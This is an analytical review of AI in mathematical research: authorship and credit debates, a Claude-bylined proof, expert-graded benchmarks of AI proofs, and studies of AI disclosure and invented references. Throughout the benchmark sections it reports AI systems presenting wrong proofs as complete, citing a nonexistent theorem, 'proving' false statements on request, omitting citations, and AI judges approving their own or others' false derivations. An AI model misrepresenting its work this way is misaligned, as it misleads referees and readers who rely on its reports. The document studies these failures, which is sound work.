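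Gowers also supposes that language models could explain the proofs very well, in as much or as little detail as anyone wants, so that the proofs would not be unreadable. People would clearly lose the satisfaction of struggling with a problem for months or years and then solving it. He would be sad to see that go, since it has sustained him for forty years, but he finds it hard to defend doing mathematics the slow way just because a tiny fraction of the world's population enjoys it. Most theorems might end up without names, as most stars do, and people might be content with that once the change was over.

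Because Gowers worries about losing human expertise, he suggests a different way of giving credit. Suppose Person A gets a language model to solve an important open problem with a single prompt, and the proof is formalized. Person B then digests the solution and explains it so that other mathematicians can learn from it. Gowers thinks B should get "the lion's share of the credit". This credit would be less like admiration for talent or speed and more like the gratitude people feel towards someone who has written a beautiful textbook. But he doubts that even this job is safe, because a later model might write the ideal textbook for each reader.

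Gowers is also unsure what human authorship means for results that already exist. An OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He says that people explained the proof superbly and that the model relied on difficult mathematics by others, but nobody has credited the solution itself to a human, and he thinks nobody should.

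The question also affects him personally. He has twice watched a model solve, on its first attempt, a problem he liked and had thought hard about. He found this "not particularly pleasant", though he was quite pleased to see the problems solved. The experience was much like having another mathematician solve them first.

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University in Beijing, proposes giving no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit might remain for the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept, or the acceptance of responsibility. Under this rule, Person B would get little credit once models explain proofs well, whereas Gowers would reward B for having understood and taught something. Guo's rule also makes the value of a piece of work depend on its date. A lemma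 that took a student six months could lose its credit when a company releases a better model, which seems hard on the student.

### What defenders can reply

The Leiden Declaration extends responsibility to "the completeness and accuracy of citations" as well as correctness. Its defenders can point out that Lean cannot detect a missing reference or a rediscovery, and that it accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement. So even in the future Gowers imagines, somebody would have to vouch that a result is new and means what people think it means. Gowers could respond that models will learn to do this too. That may well happen, but his thought experiment's assumption that the proofs are correct doesn't establish it.

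They can also say that his case is extreme. Trombetti (2026), a professor in Naples, describes a more mixed case in *ProofForum*, in which an AI system produces a proof after hundreds or perhaps thousands of prompts, while a person chooses the problem, guides the exploration and selects the final argument. Trombetti treats who contributed what as a hard question, but in this case at least a person can answer for the paper. Authors can describe such a division of labour briefly, as Enayat does when he writes that he conceived his essay and supplied its principal arguments, and that ChatGPT helped with formulations, structure and references.

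Michael Harris defended human authorship in exchanges with readers of his newsletter in the summer of 2026, speaking for himself and not for the working group. He wrote that when he travelled from New York to Philadelphia by train, nobody suggested paying the fare to the train itself, although it did most of the work. He could not think of a case in which someone receives credit for an unintentional act, such as sneezing. He also wrote that he looked forward to hearing prosecutors argue that an AI system that had hacked into a dam deserved a long jail sentence.

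The train example shows that doing most of the work is not enough to earn credit. But the fare went to the railway company, and passengers do not take credit for moving the train. Taken literally, the comparison supports crediting the AI company at least as much as the mathematician who typed the prompt. The jail example is stronger, because most people would look for a human or a company to hold accountable.

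One reader thought it illogical to deny authorship to an AI system that autonomously proves a theorem and writes an original paper. Harris replied that logic would not settle the matter. He supported admitting only human authors as a political proposal, and said people with strong views should lobby editorial boards. The reader accused him of inconsistency, because if the word "author" has no fixed meaning, a machine's lack of intention cannot settle whether it counts as one. This is a fair criticism of the sneezing example, but it doesn't refute the political argument, because authorship is a convention and a profession can choose the convention that best serves it.

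Another reader agreed that journals should accept only human authors, and asked whether a human could then cite the unit distance result without violating the declaration. The declaration does not prohibit this. The same reader doubted Harris's claim that Gowers opposes human-only journals, and nothing in Gowers's post supports it. A journal could require a person to take responsibility for each paper, even if the paper states that no person found the proof. Harris and Gowers may therefore disagree more about what the word "author" should mean than about what journals should do.

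### The paper with Claude's byline

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper under the byline "Claude, Anthropic". It settles the invariant subspace problem, which concerns linear operators, rules that transform vectors while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant under an operator if the operator never moves a vector out of it. For example, stretching the plane horizontally keeps every vector on the horizontal axis on that axis. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a complex, separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting used in quantum mechanics, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. The paper constructs an operator that has no such subspace.

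According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), the paper's closing note states that an internal research version of Claude obtained the proof on 14 November, and that Anthropic researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the writing. The proof also has a Lean version. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three independent checkers accepted this version and that its formal statement matches the problem. The paper is therefore an unusually clear test of the authorship clause, because the proof's correctness is not at issue.

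The byline conflicts with the clause that credit "should not be given to automated systems". But if the researchers had replaced Claude's name with their own, they would have taken credit for a discovery that, by their own account, the model made. Under the declaration, an author should both discover a result and vouch for it. Here the model made the discovery and the researchers who confirmed the proof are in a position to vouch for it, but a single list of names doesn't distinguish these roles.

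The paper handles citation rather well. It acknowledges that on 5 November, while working on the proof, Claude read a construction from an October result by OpenAI on a related, more modest problem. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, OpenAI's construction keeps the blocks of the operator separate, while Claude's links copies of the same block through small perturbations. Few human authors record so exactly when they drew on earlier work. Claude's paper can do so because the model looked the construction up, but it can't be as precise about anything the model absorbed in training. The construction Claude read also comes from another AI company's result, so a reader who wants to know which people's ideas lay behind it must go back a further step.

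In January 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer. Within days someone found a gap that the pair could not close. They withdrew the paper and promised to make no further announcement until other specialists had reviewed the work, and in 2016 they published the part that was still valuable. Anthropic could withdraw a paper too, but the company or its staff would have to make any promise about future conduct, and the byline leaves uncertain who that would be. Naming the researchers who confirmed the argument, as guarantors rather than discoverers, would tell readers whom to ask.

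Anthropic's other famous result of the season, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, had a human name on it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, had announced it two weeks earlier in a personal statement, saying he discovered it "working with Claude", as quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Headlines assigned credit according to whose name was on each result. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credited the worker, with help from AI, while the Spanish article on invariant subspaces asks in its title whether an AI solved the problem.

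Alpöge's announcement fits the authorship clause better but the older norm of personal verification worse. He said the proof was more than 250,000 pages long. At one page a minute without sleep, a person would need almost six months to read it, so readers have to rely on Lean for assurance that it is correct. The five pages that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed are closer to traditional mathematics, regardless of who is named as the author.

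Cătălin Badea has also taken the role of Gowers's Person B. Within days, he published a self-contained explanation of Claude's construction on Hexagon, a new repository that lists works as "contributed by" a person. Under Gowers's proposal, Badea would deserve most of the credit if people learn the construction from his account. The Leiden Declaration's defenders can welcome this too, since a named human takes responsibility for the explanation. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) go further than the declaration in *AI and Mathematical Research*, where one of their nine principles is that the profession must rethink authorship and recognition. The Claude paper supports this principle. The declaration's clause works as a rule about who must answer for a result, but it is a poor guide to who found it.

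### Training on published work

The Leiden Declaration proposes that nobody should use authors' material to train AI without consent, and that publishing agreements should let authors opt out.

Gowers replies that this recommendation assumes journals are the main way of circulating results. Once a paper is on arXiv, he thinks, an author can hardly ask developers not to train on it, so the recommendation would protect only the tiny fraction of papers that are not posted there. He also asks what right the training infringes. Mathematicians are usually delighted when other people learn from their papers, so he argues that anyone who objects to machines doing the same must have some reason for not wanting machines to get better at mathematics. He can imagine such reasons, including a fear that mathematical ability will carry over into more dangerous kinds of reasoning.

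His point about arXiv is right as a prediction but weaker as a defence, because making a paper free to read does not permit every use of it. Under arXiv's standard licence, authors let the server distribute a paper but keep their copyright. The comparison with human readers is harder to answer. A student who learns from a paper may later cite it, referee for its author or correct it, while a company may sell a model trained on it without doing any of these. But people also use what they learned to work for banks and weapons laboratories, and their teachers cannot stop them.

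In its separate appeal to commercial AI, the working group gives the sort of reason Gowers asks for. Automatic proof checking lets developers generate and check vast numbers of problems and use the results to train general-purpose models. Some of those models are then used in warfare and mass surveillance, which many mathematicians never expected their work to support. On this view, consent matters because authors should have some say in what their work helps to build. Bachman, by contrast, suggests that proven mathematics is a product of humanity, and that extending it faster may require some loss of individual credit.

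Harris has tried to assert such control over his own papers by forbidding people to formalize them. He told readers that he did not expect to be able to enforce the ban, but wanted to show that human decisions about the future of mathematics are at least conceivable. A reader pointed out that an AI system might formalize his results incidentally. Opting out of training raises the same difficulty, because an author's ideas would remain in other people's papers, surveys and lecture notes. Consent would not fix citation either, because a model trained only on willing authors' work would still lose the link between ideas and their sources.

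The law had not settled the matter by late 2026. Early US rulings on AI training were divided. A statement by the Association for Human Mathematics against OpenAI's mass release of manuscripts noted that the company was still defending copyright suits in October (AHM, 2026). Copyright protects a paper's wording but not its ideas, so even if authors won all these cases, neither AI-generated proofs nor human ones would have to cite the sources of their lemmas.

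## How AI proofs fare when experts grade them

Mathematicians can already test the Leiden Declaration's warning about unreliable proofs by giving AI systems a fixed set of problems and grading the proofs they produce. Many tests, however, grade only the final answer, which a model can reach through invalid reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly on a leading American school contest in 2026, but over five runs it proved only 18.1% of the results in *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test drawn from research in theoretical computer science. The comparison is rough because the research problems are much harder and AI systems checked the proofs.

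In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues were the first to evaluate language models' written proofs on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that demands full arguments. They tested 11 leading models on the 2025 problems and concluded that the models had substantial limitations in writing rigorous proofs. This March 2025 finding was out of date within months. In July an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Former medallists graded its proofs. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, which the olympiad certified.

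Olympiad problems are meant for teenagers to solve in a few hours, so these scores are weak evidence of how well AI handles research problems. Two groups have since had experts grade AI-generated proofs for research problems.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

In early December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe how they narrowed down the results. Aletheia includes a verifier, an AI component that reads a proof in ordinary prose and judges whether it is correct. The verifier let 212 responses through. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant field, reduced these to 27, and specialists then examined the survivors and asked outside experts about novelty. The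 team marked 12 of the 212 as ambiguous and gave the other 200 a definite verdict:

| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 9 | 4.5% |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 | 2% |

More than two thirds of the proofs that an AI verifier had approved were wrong. The 50 solutions that missed the point mostly answered an easier question than the intended one because the problem's wording allowed it, as happened with Erdős problem 124.

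In five of the nine cases already in the literature, Aletheia found the published solution itself. In the other four it wrote its own proof, and people later discovered an earlier solution. One earlier solution was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realised that it settled a question of Erdős's. Another problem was a variant of a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's logs and found no sign that it had copied these solutions directly, but they could not rule out that it had absorbed them in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

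They also found it harder to establish that a solution was new than that it was correct. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to four as they searched further, consulted outside experts and published, each time because of earlier work in the literature rather than a mathematical error. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives five, presumably from an earlier version of the paper. Two of the final four answer only one part of a longer question, and the team's experts thought none of the four substantial enough for a research paper.

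Thirteen useful answers to 700 problems do not amount to a success rate of about 2%. *From Solvers to Research* points out that the 13 include solutions Aletheia located rather than devised, and that some of the 700 problems were listed as open only because nobody had updated the website. People also never graded the 488 responses that the verifier held back, some of which may have been correct.

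Grading the proofs involved some judgment. Five mathematicians read Aletheia's first proof for problem 1051, which appealed to "standard comparison theorems" at an important step. Four accepted this, one called the proof incorrect, and they still disagreed after debating it.

### First Proof's first two rounds

The First Proof project, run by university mathematicians, tests AI on problems whose answers the models cannot have seen. *First Proof* (2026) specifies that each question should have come up naturally in a mathematician's own research, and that the mathematician should have solved it but not yet posted the solution online. In February 2026 the organisers released ten such questions and gave anyone a week to try them while the answers stayed encrypted. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten.

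Nobody formally graded that round. *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, an article on Harvard's mathematics website, reports that AI systems collectively solved at least six of the problems. But the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, and they sometimes could not tell how much of the work people had done.

The organisers ran every system themselves in the second round. *Nature* called this round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is software that calls a model many times, for example to split a problem into steps and check the results. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

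Thirty experts refereed the solutions in early June. Each solution went to two or three referees, who were not told which system had produced it. They could rate it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. To separate minor from major errors, the editors asked referees whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the problem without anyone reviewing the correction.

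The editors passed 17 of the 39 solutions, asked for major revisions to 3 and rejected 19. One harness, ProofCouncil, produced nothing on one problem because OpenAI's servers returned errors. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. On a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ProofCouncil impressed the referees with an argument that differed from the human one and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry by Larry Guth of MIT.

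The failures often matched the Leiden Declaration's description of convincing but wrong arguments. Referees repeatedly found solutions that explained routine steps in detail but the hardest step only briefly. On Guth's problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth, which contains no such theorem. On the heat equation, the same model used a result that holds "almost everywhere" as though it held everywhere, an error that Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would struggle to isolate.

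However, at least five of the 19 rejected solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, although much of the argument in one of them was still written as if it were finished. A reader with no special skill could have known to distrust the other four.

A passing grade also covered only the mathematics, because the editors told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible solution below minor revisions, however bad its citations. Three systems solved a problem by the geometer Richard Schwartz, and all three followed his recent paper on Möbius bands made of paper. Two even reused his labels without citing the paper, and the third cited it only as background for a different part of the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted such work would have been accused of plagiarism. Referees flagged missing or wrong references in at least eight of ChatGPT's ten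 solutions.

### The October round

First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems in October 2026. The page limit for the human proofs rose from 8 to 12. About thirty referees again graded the solutions without knowing which system had written each one, but the scoring had changed. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each solution received a correctness score between −1 and 1 and counted as correct from 0.5 upward. A system that declined to answer got zero, so if a right proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a system could expect to gain from submitting a proof only when the proof was more likely to be right than wrong.

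The table gives the results of both graded rounds, with the models that Abouzaid and colleagues and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) list for each system:

| Round | System | Main model | Submitted | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one query per problem | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 9 | 6 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
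| June | Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 10 | 9 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| October | Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 |

The best systems had improved. ProofCouncil failed on a third of its submissions in June and a tenth in October. First Proof (2026) reported that its cost for the whole set also fell, from about $3,200 to $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra cost only $36 for all ten problems. A harness does not guarantee better proofs. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but passed on fewer problems than the model did alone.

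Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Every solution from the harness built on it contained major errors, and referees judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's leading model of December 2025. Because of results like this, the share of submitted solutions that failed across all systems fell only from 56% in June to 49% in October, even though the best system was by then wrong only one time in ten.

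### Tests of error detection

Authors and editors who cannot call on thirty specialists may ask another AI system to check a proof. *QEDBench* (February 2026) compared the marks that seven AI judges and human experts gave to university-level proofs. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), summarising research that includes these results, reports that AI judges rewarded solutions that invented algebraic facts to force the desired conclusion, and in some cases gave false derivations nearly perfect marks.

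Later automatic graders seem better. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), published in August, uses one that agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time. According to that grader, GPT-5.6-Pro solved 68% of 300 tasks taken from recent papers in theoretical computer science. Because this figure comes from an automatic grader, it is weaker evidence than a referee's verdict.

It also matters which session of a model does the checking. In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues on First Proof's June problems, AI workers applied the standard review instructions to their own intermediate results and rejected 3 of 831. A fresh session of the same model then reviewed 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The workers had apparently solved seven problems, and one of those solutions failed this second review. The 206 results were not a random sample, and no human confirmed the rejections. Still, the experiment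 gives authors a good reason not to rely on a chatbot's assurance that it has checked its own proof.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses First Proof's referee reports to build a benchmark from 16 of the June solutions. Three are fully correct, and the other 13 contain 24 known errors. With so few errors, each additional one that a checker finds raises its detection rate by about four percentage points.

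Much less is known about how many errors people miss. First Proof treats the referees' verdict as correct, so its results can't reveal a mistake that all the referees overlooked. The organisers also did not mix human-written proofs in with the anonymous AI ones, so they could not test whether experts overlook more errors in fluent AI prose than in a colleague's draft.

Another kind of test asks a model to prove a false theorem, to see whether it objects. On BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark that *Theorist Toolbox* describes, the strongest model tested produced a "proof" about 29% of the time. That rate should not be applied to current models, but the problem had not disappeared by June 2026, when Princeton's Momus argued for the wrong answer on two First Proof problems. Neither problem suggested a false answer, since one asked whether a certain structure exists and the other whether a certain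 map does. Momus's developers say that technical faults corrupted parts of the run.

A model that writes supposed proofs of false statements on request is especially risky for work on open problems, because nobody knows beforehand whether a conjecture is true. A referee who believes the conjecture may be too quick to accept a proof of it.

### From test scores to journal submissions

These error rates apply to particular systems on small sets of particular problems. If the October problems were a random sample of research questions, seven passes out of ten would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The rise from five passes in June to seven in October could therefore be chance, but real progress is more likely given the steady improvement since early 2025.

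The organisers also chose the problems with AI in mind. In April 2026 they tested the June candidates on several weaker models, none of which solved any of the ten problems they used. This makes the set harder for AI than an ordinary sample would be. The set is easy in another respect, because a human had already found a fairly short proof of each result.

How often a model fails depends greatly on the problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked five models to settle 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each, and used Lean to check the proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four models solved none. On First Proof's October problems, GPT-6 Astra's proofs passed for 70%.

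The difference in success rates matters even when someone checks the output, because a checker who receives more wrong proofs will miss more of them, just as referees miss more errors when they receive more weak papers. If a checker approved every correct proof and caught 90% of the wrong ones, 76% of the approved proofs would be wrong at a success rate of 3%, but only 4% at a success rate of 70%. An enthusiast who asks a chatbot to settle famous conjectures is closer to the 3% case, and a mathematician who asks it for a lemma is closer to the 70% case.

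Authors also decide what to submit, and OpenAI's October release shows how much this can affect the reliability of published proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems and that the company published papers on 372 of them. The company published no papers on the problems the model failed to solve. Besides the three proofs it withdrew, 14 had needed repairs within four days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. More errors may still turn up, but the published papers are evidently far more reliable than the raw attempts in First Proof or the Google DeepMind study.

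Nothing obliges other authors to be so selective. If a journal received equal numbers of solutions from ProofCouncil and Humanize, at their October quality, 55% would be wrong. Better models don't solve this problem while people continue to use weaker ones. Wrong proofs may also be submitted more often, since a correct proof usually needs only one submission but an author may send a wrong one to several journals. Weaker systems aren't always cheaper. Humanize's run cost about $2,000, more than fifty times as much as GPT-6 Astra's. An author might prefer an open-weight model for privacy or independence from the large companies, or might use whatever free chatbot is available and not check the proof.

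Graded tests therefore cannot measure the error rate of the AI-assisted papers that journals receive. To measure it, an editor would have to draw a random sample of real submissions, establish how the authors used AI, and pay specialists to check every proof.

### The declaration's first threat, in May and in October

First Proof ran its second test from 28 May to 1 June 2026, as the period that the Leiden Declaration describes was ending. The results came out eight days after the declaration, too late for its working group to cite, but they are evidence of the first threat it describes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the leading public model, failed on half the problems. Its failed proofs had the kind of errors the declaration warns about, with false lemmas and nonexistent theorems in otherwise competent prose.

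By October this no longer fairly described the best systems on problems of this size, though it still fit the open-weight system. GPT-6 Astra still got three answers in ten wrong, which is far too many for anyone to trust its proofs without reading them. The declaration is still right that automated techniques "can" produce deceptive proofs, but readers now need to ask which system wrote the proof and how hard the problem was.

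The evidence is weaker for the declaration's further claim that readers struggle to distinguish such arguments from real proofs. First Proof's referees usually agreed and delivered their verdicts within days. But they were specialists whom the problems' authors had recommended, and they worked in groups of two or three with little other work to do. Few journals can arrange that for every submission.

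AI models' citations have improved more slowly than the correctness of their proofs. First Proof reports that frontier models cited the literature substantially better in October than before, but referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

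## What counts of papers and surveys show about AI use, disclosure and invented references

Graded tests measure what AI systems can prove, but not how many mathematicians use them or whether they disclose it. Researchers have studied these questions by counting submissions, searching papers for words common in AI-generated text, reading disclosure statements, checking bibliographies and polling mathematicians. Much of this work covers biomedicine, computer science or research as a whole, so its rates may not hold in mathematics.

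### More papers from more authors

Journals that use ScholarOne, a submission platform, received 33% more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. These figures cover all fields and come from *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) by Josh Dahl, who runs the platform. Submissions rose by 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter, and by 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Dahl says this pattern fits honest growth as well as low-effort AI-assisted papers aimed at the journals least able to screen them. Chance probably explains some of it too, since a journal that received unusually few papers in 2025 would be placed in the smallest group and then return to its usual level.

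Dahl gives no separate figure for mathematics. The evidence from mathematics journals is still mostly testimony, such as Scientific American's report that editors are overwhelmed. Publishers could settle the matter by releasing monthly counts of submissions and rejections for their mathematics journals.

Mathematics preprints are much easier to count. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions across all fields in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, despite a new monthly limit on each submitter (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, shows that mathematics grew the most. Excluding papers also listed under computer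 science, arXiv received 3,945 mathematics papers in September 2025 and 8,203 in September 2026. Mathematics submissions had been growing by about 7% a year until late 2025.

About two thirds of the growth came from a larger number of authors, and the rest from more papers per author and smaller teams. Single-author papers rose from 1,142 to 3,049. The number of people with more than five mathematics papers in the month rose from 3 to 53, but their papers are a small part of the increase.

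AI is the likely cause of the faster growth across arXiv, although Contaldi's data cannot show which papers used it. Growth sped up a few months after companies released models that could work for long periods without supervision, and most in fields where people can do all their research at a desk. Annual growth rose from 4% to 22% in theoretical particle physics but fell from 14% to 11% in experimental particle physics. For Contaldi's own paper, an AI agent did the analysis and wrote the first draft under his direction in less than four hours. He estimates that the job would otherwise have taken at least a week.

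Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, compare mathematics with a weighted mix of 18 other arXiv fields that had tracked it closely through 2025. From January to August 2026 mathematics had 47,127 listings, 33.5% more than a year earlier but only 11.9% more than if it had kept pace with the mix. Contaldi, who compares mathematics with its own earlier trend, finds an excess of about 27%. Both results can be right, because researchers in the other fields also had access to AI and the comparison by Nee and colleagues subtracts whatever AI added there. Their 11.9% measures how far mathematics pulled ahead of the other fields, and AI's total effect on mathematics could be considerably larger.

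The number of papers can rise without more AI-generated proofs. Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, imagines a mathematician whose language model finds a lemma from the 1990s that she can adapt, finds a counterexample to a step she was about to spend weeks on, and speeds up her program. The strategy and every line of the proof are hers, but she finishes in half the time. If most mathematicians worked like this, output could double without any AI-generated proofs.

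### What word counts can detect

Most estimates of AI use in academic writing rely on word frequencies. Language models use certain words more often than people do, so researchers use older papers to predict how often a word would appear without AI, and compare the prediction with its actual frequency. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) found the word "these" in 50% of biomedical abstracts from December 2025, compared with the 33% predicted from the earlier trend.

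The gap of 17 percentage points is already a minimum for AI use, and a little algebra raises it. Let β be the share of abstracts that a model wrote or edited, and let p be the unknown share of those abstracts that contain "these". Then

0.50 = 0.33(1 − β) + pβ.

Since p cannot be more than 1, β must be at least (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 25%. The true share is probably higher, because many AI-edited abstracts will not contain the word. For research as a whole, *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) finds that surplus papers with AI-favoured words made up about 12% of all papers published in 2024. Colour names, used as a control, showed no such jump.

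The evidence on mathematics mainly shows how it ranks against other fields. Contaldi cites an analysis of arXiv abstracts in which AI-modified text spread fastest in computer science and slowest in mathematics. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers mathematics among other fields, reports that its estimates came within 3.5 percentage points of the truth in tests. That is precise enough for a field where AI editing is common, but in a field where it is rare, the error could be as large as the estimate.

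The word counts also measure AI use in writing, whereas the debate is about proofs. They miss a proof that a mathematician gets from a model and writes up by hand, but they clearly register a chatbot's corrections to the English in a paper whose theorem was proved unaided. Mathematics may therefore rank low as much because its papers contain little prose as because mathematicians make little use of AI.

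Word counts also become less reliable with time. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that well-known AI-style words grew less common in arXiv abstracts from April 2024. The drop came too early for newer models to explain it, which suggests that authors had learned to avoid those words. This would lower estimates of AI use. People may also pick up AI-style words from what they read, which would raise them.

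### How many authors disclose

Most journals have rules about AI, but hardly any of their papers disclose using it. He and Bu, in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025), examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers from all fields, and searched 164,579 full texts for disclosures. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) summarises their findings. About 70% of the journals had a policy on AI, but about 0.1% of the full texts published since 2023 disclosed any use. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. If 12% of papers were written with AI help, as the word counts for 2024 suggest, fewer than one in twenty of those papers disclosed it. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap between use and disclosure.

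Much of the gap between AI use and disclosure may be innocent. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) suggests that polishing and editing text may partly explain it, and many authors would no more declare this than the use of a spell-checker. A journal may also have adopted its policy after the authors submitted, or collected the disclosure on a form that readers never see. One co-author may have used a chatbot without telling the others. Some authors surely keep quiet because they fear that referees will think less of the paper, but a count of missing statements cannot distinguish these cases from the innocent ones.

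Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often, at least where conferences ask them to. In the same analysis, 64% of papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR contained a disclosure, as did 40% of those at EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference that uses a checklist. However, 95 of the ICLR papers contained the same thorough statement, which is very unlikely to have described what 95 different teams did.

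Mathematics now has good data on disclosed use. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, collected all 32,944 mathematics submissions to arXiv from 1 March to 20 August 2026, including papers whose main subject was another field. They had an AI model read each one for statements about AI use and supply a quotation as evidence. Their counts give these monthly shares:

| Month in 2026 | Papers | Disclosed any AI use | Disclosed AI help with the mathematics | Disclosed AI help in constructing a proof |
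|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,265 | 4.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| April | 5,097 | 5.5% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| May | 5,525 | 7.8% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| June | 6,106 | 9.3% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| July | 6,464 | 14.9% | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| August (to the 20th) | 4,487 | 24.1% | 14.1% | 9.9% |

By August, one in ten mathematics papers acknowledged AI help in constructing a proof, a use that word counts don't detect. Over the whole period, the share of papers that disclosed help with the mathematics ranged from about 13% in metric geometry and 12% in combinatorics to under 2% in numerical analysis. Jin and colleagues were still checking a sample by hand when they published, so they could not yet say how often the model had misread a statement.

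These figures are minimums. The share may have risen because more mathematicians used AI, because more of those who used it said so, or both. The Leiden Declaration, which asks for disclosure, came out on 2 June, in the middle of the period. But the share was already rising by then, and the models also improved over the summer, so the table cannot show whether the declaration made a difference. There is also no good figure for how many mathematicians use AI in their proofs without disclosing it.

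### Invented references

Invented references are easier to count than hidden AI use. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in large bibliographic databases, then searched again for those it could not find, finally through Google Scholar. Some real works are missing from every database, so the study took the share of unmatched references before language models became common as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 this excess was 0.39% of references in arXiv preprints from all fields and 0.27% in biomedical journal articles.

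Most of the increase came from papers with no more than a tenth of their references unmatched, as one would expect if authors accept a chatbot's suggestions without checking them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who can now suspend an author for a year over them (CERN Courier, 2026).

A second large audit, of biomedical papers only, found far fewer. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues used AI to distinguish fabricated references from differences in formatting, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). One paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives their total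 as 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers.

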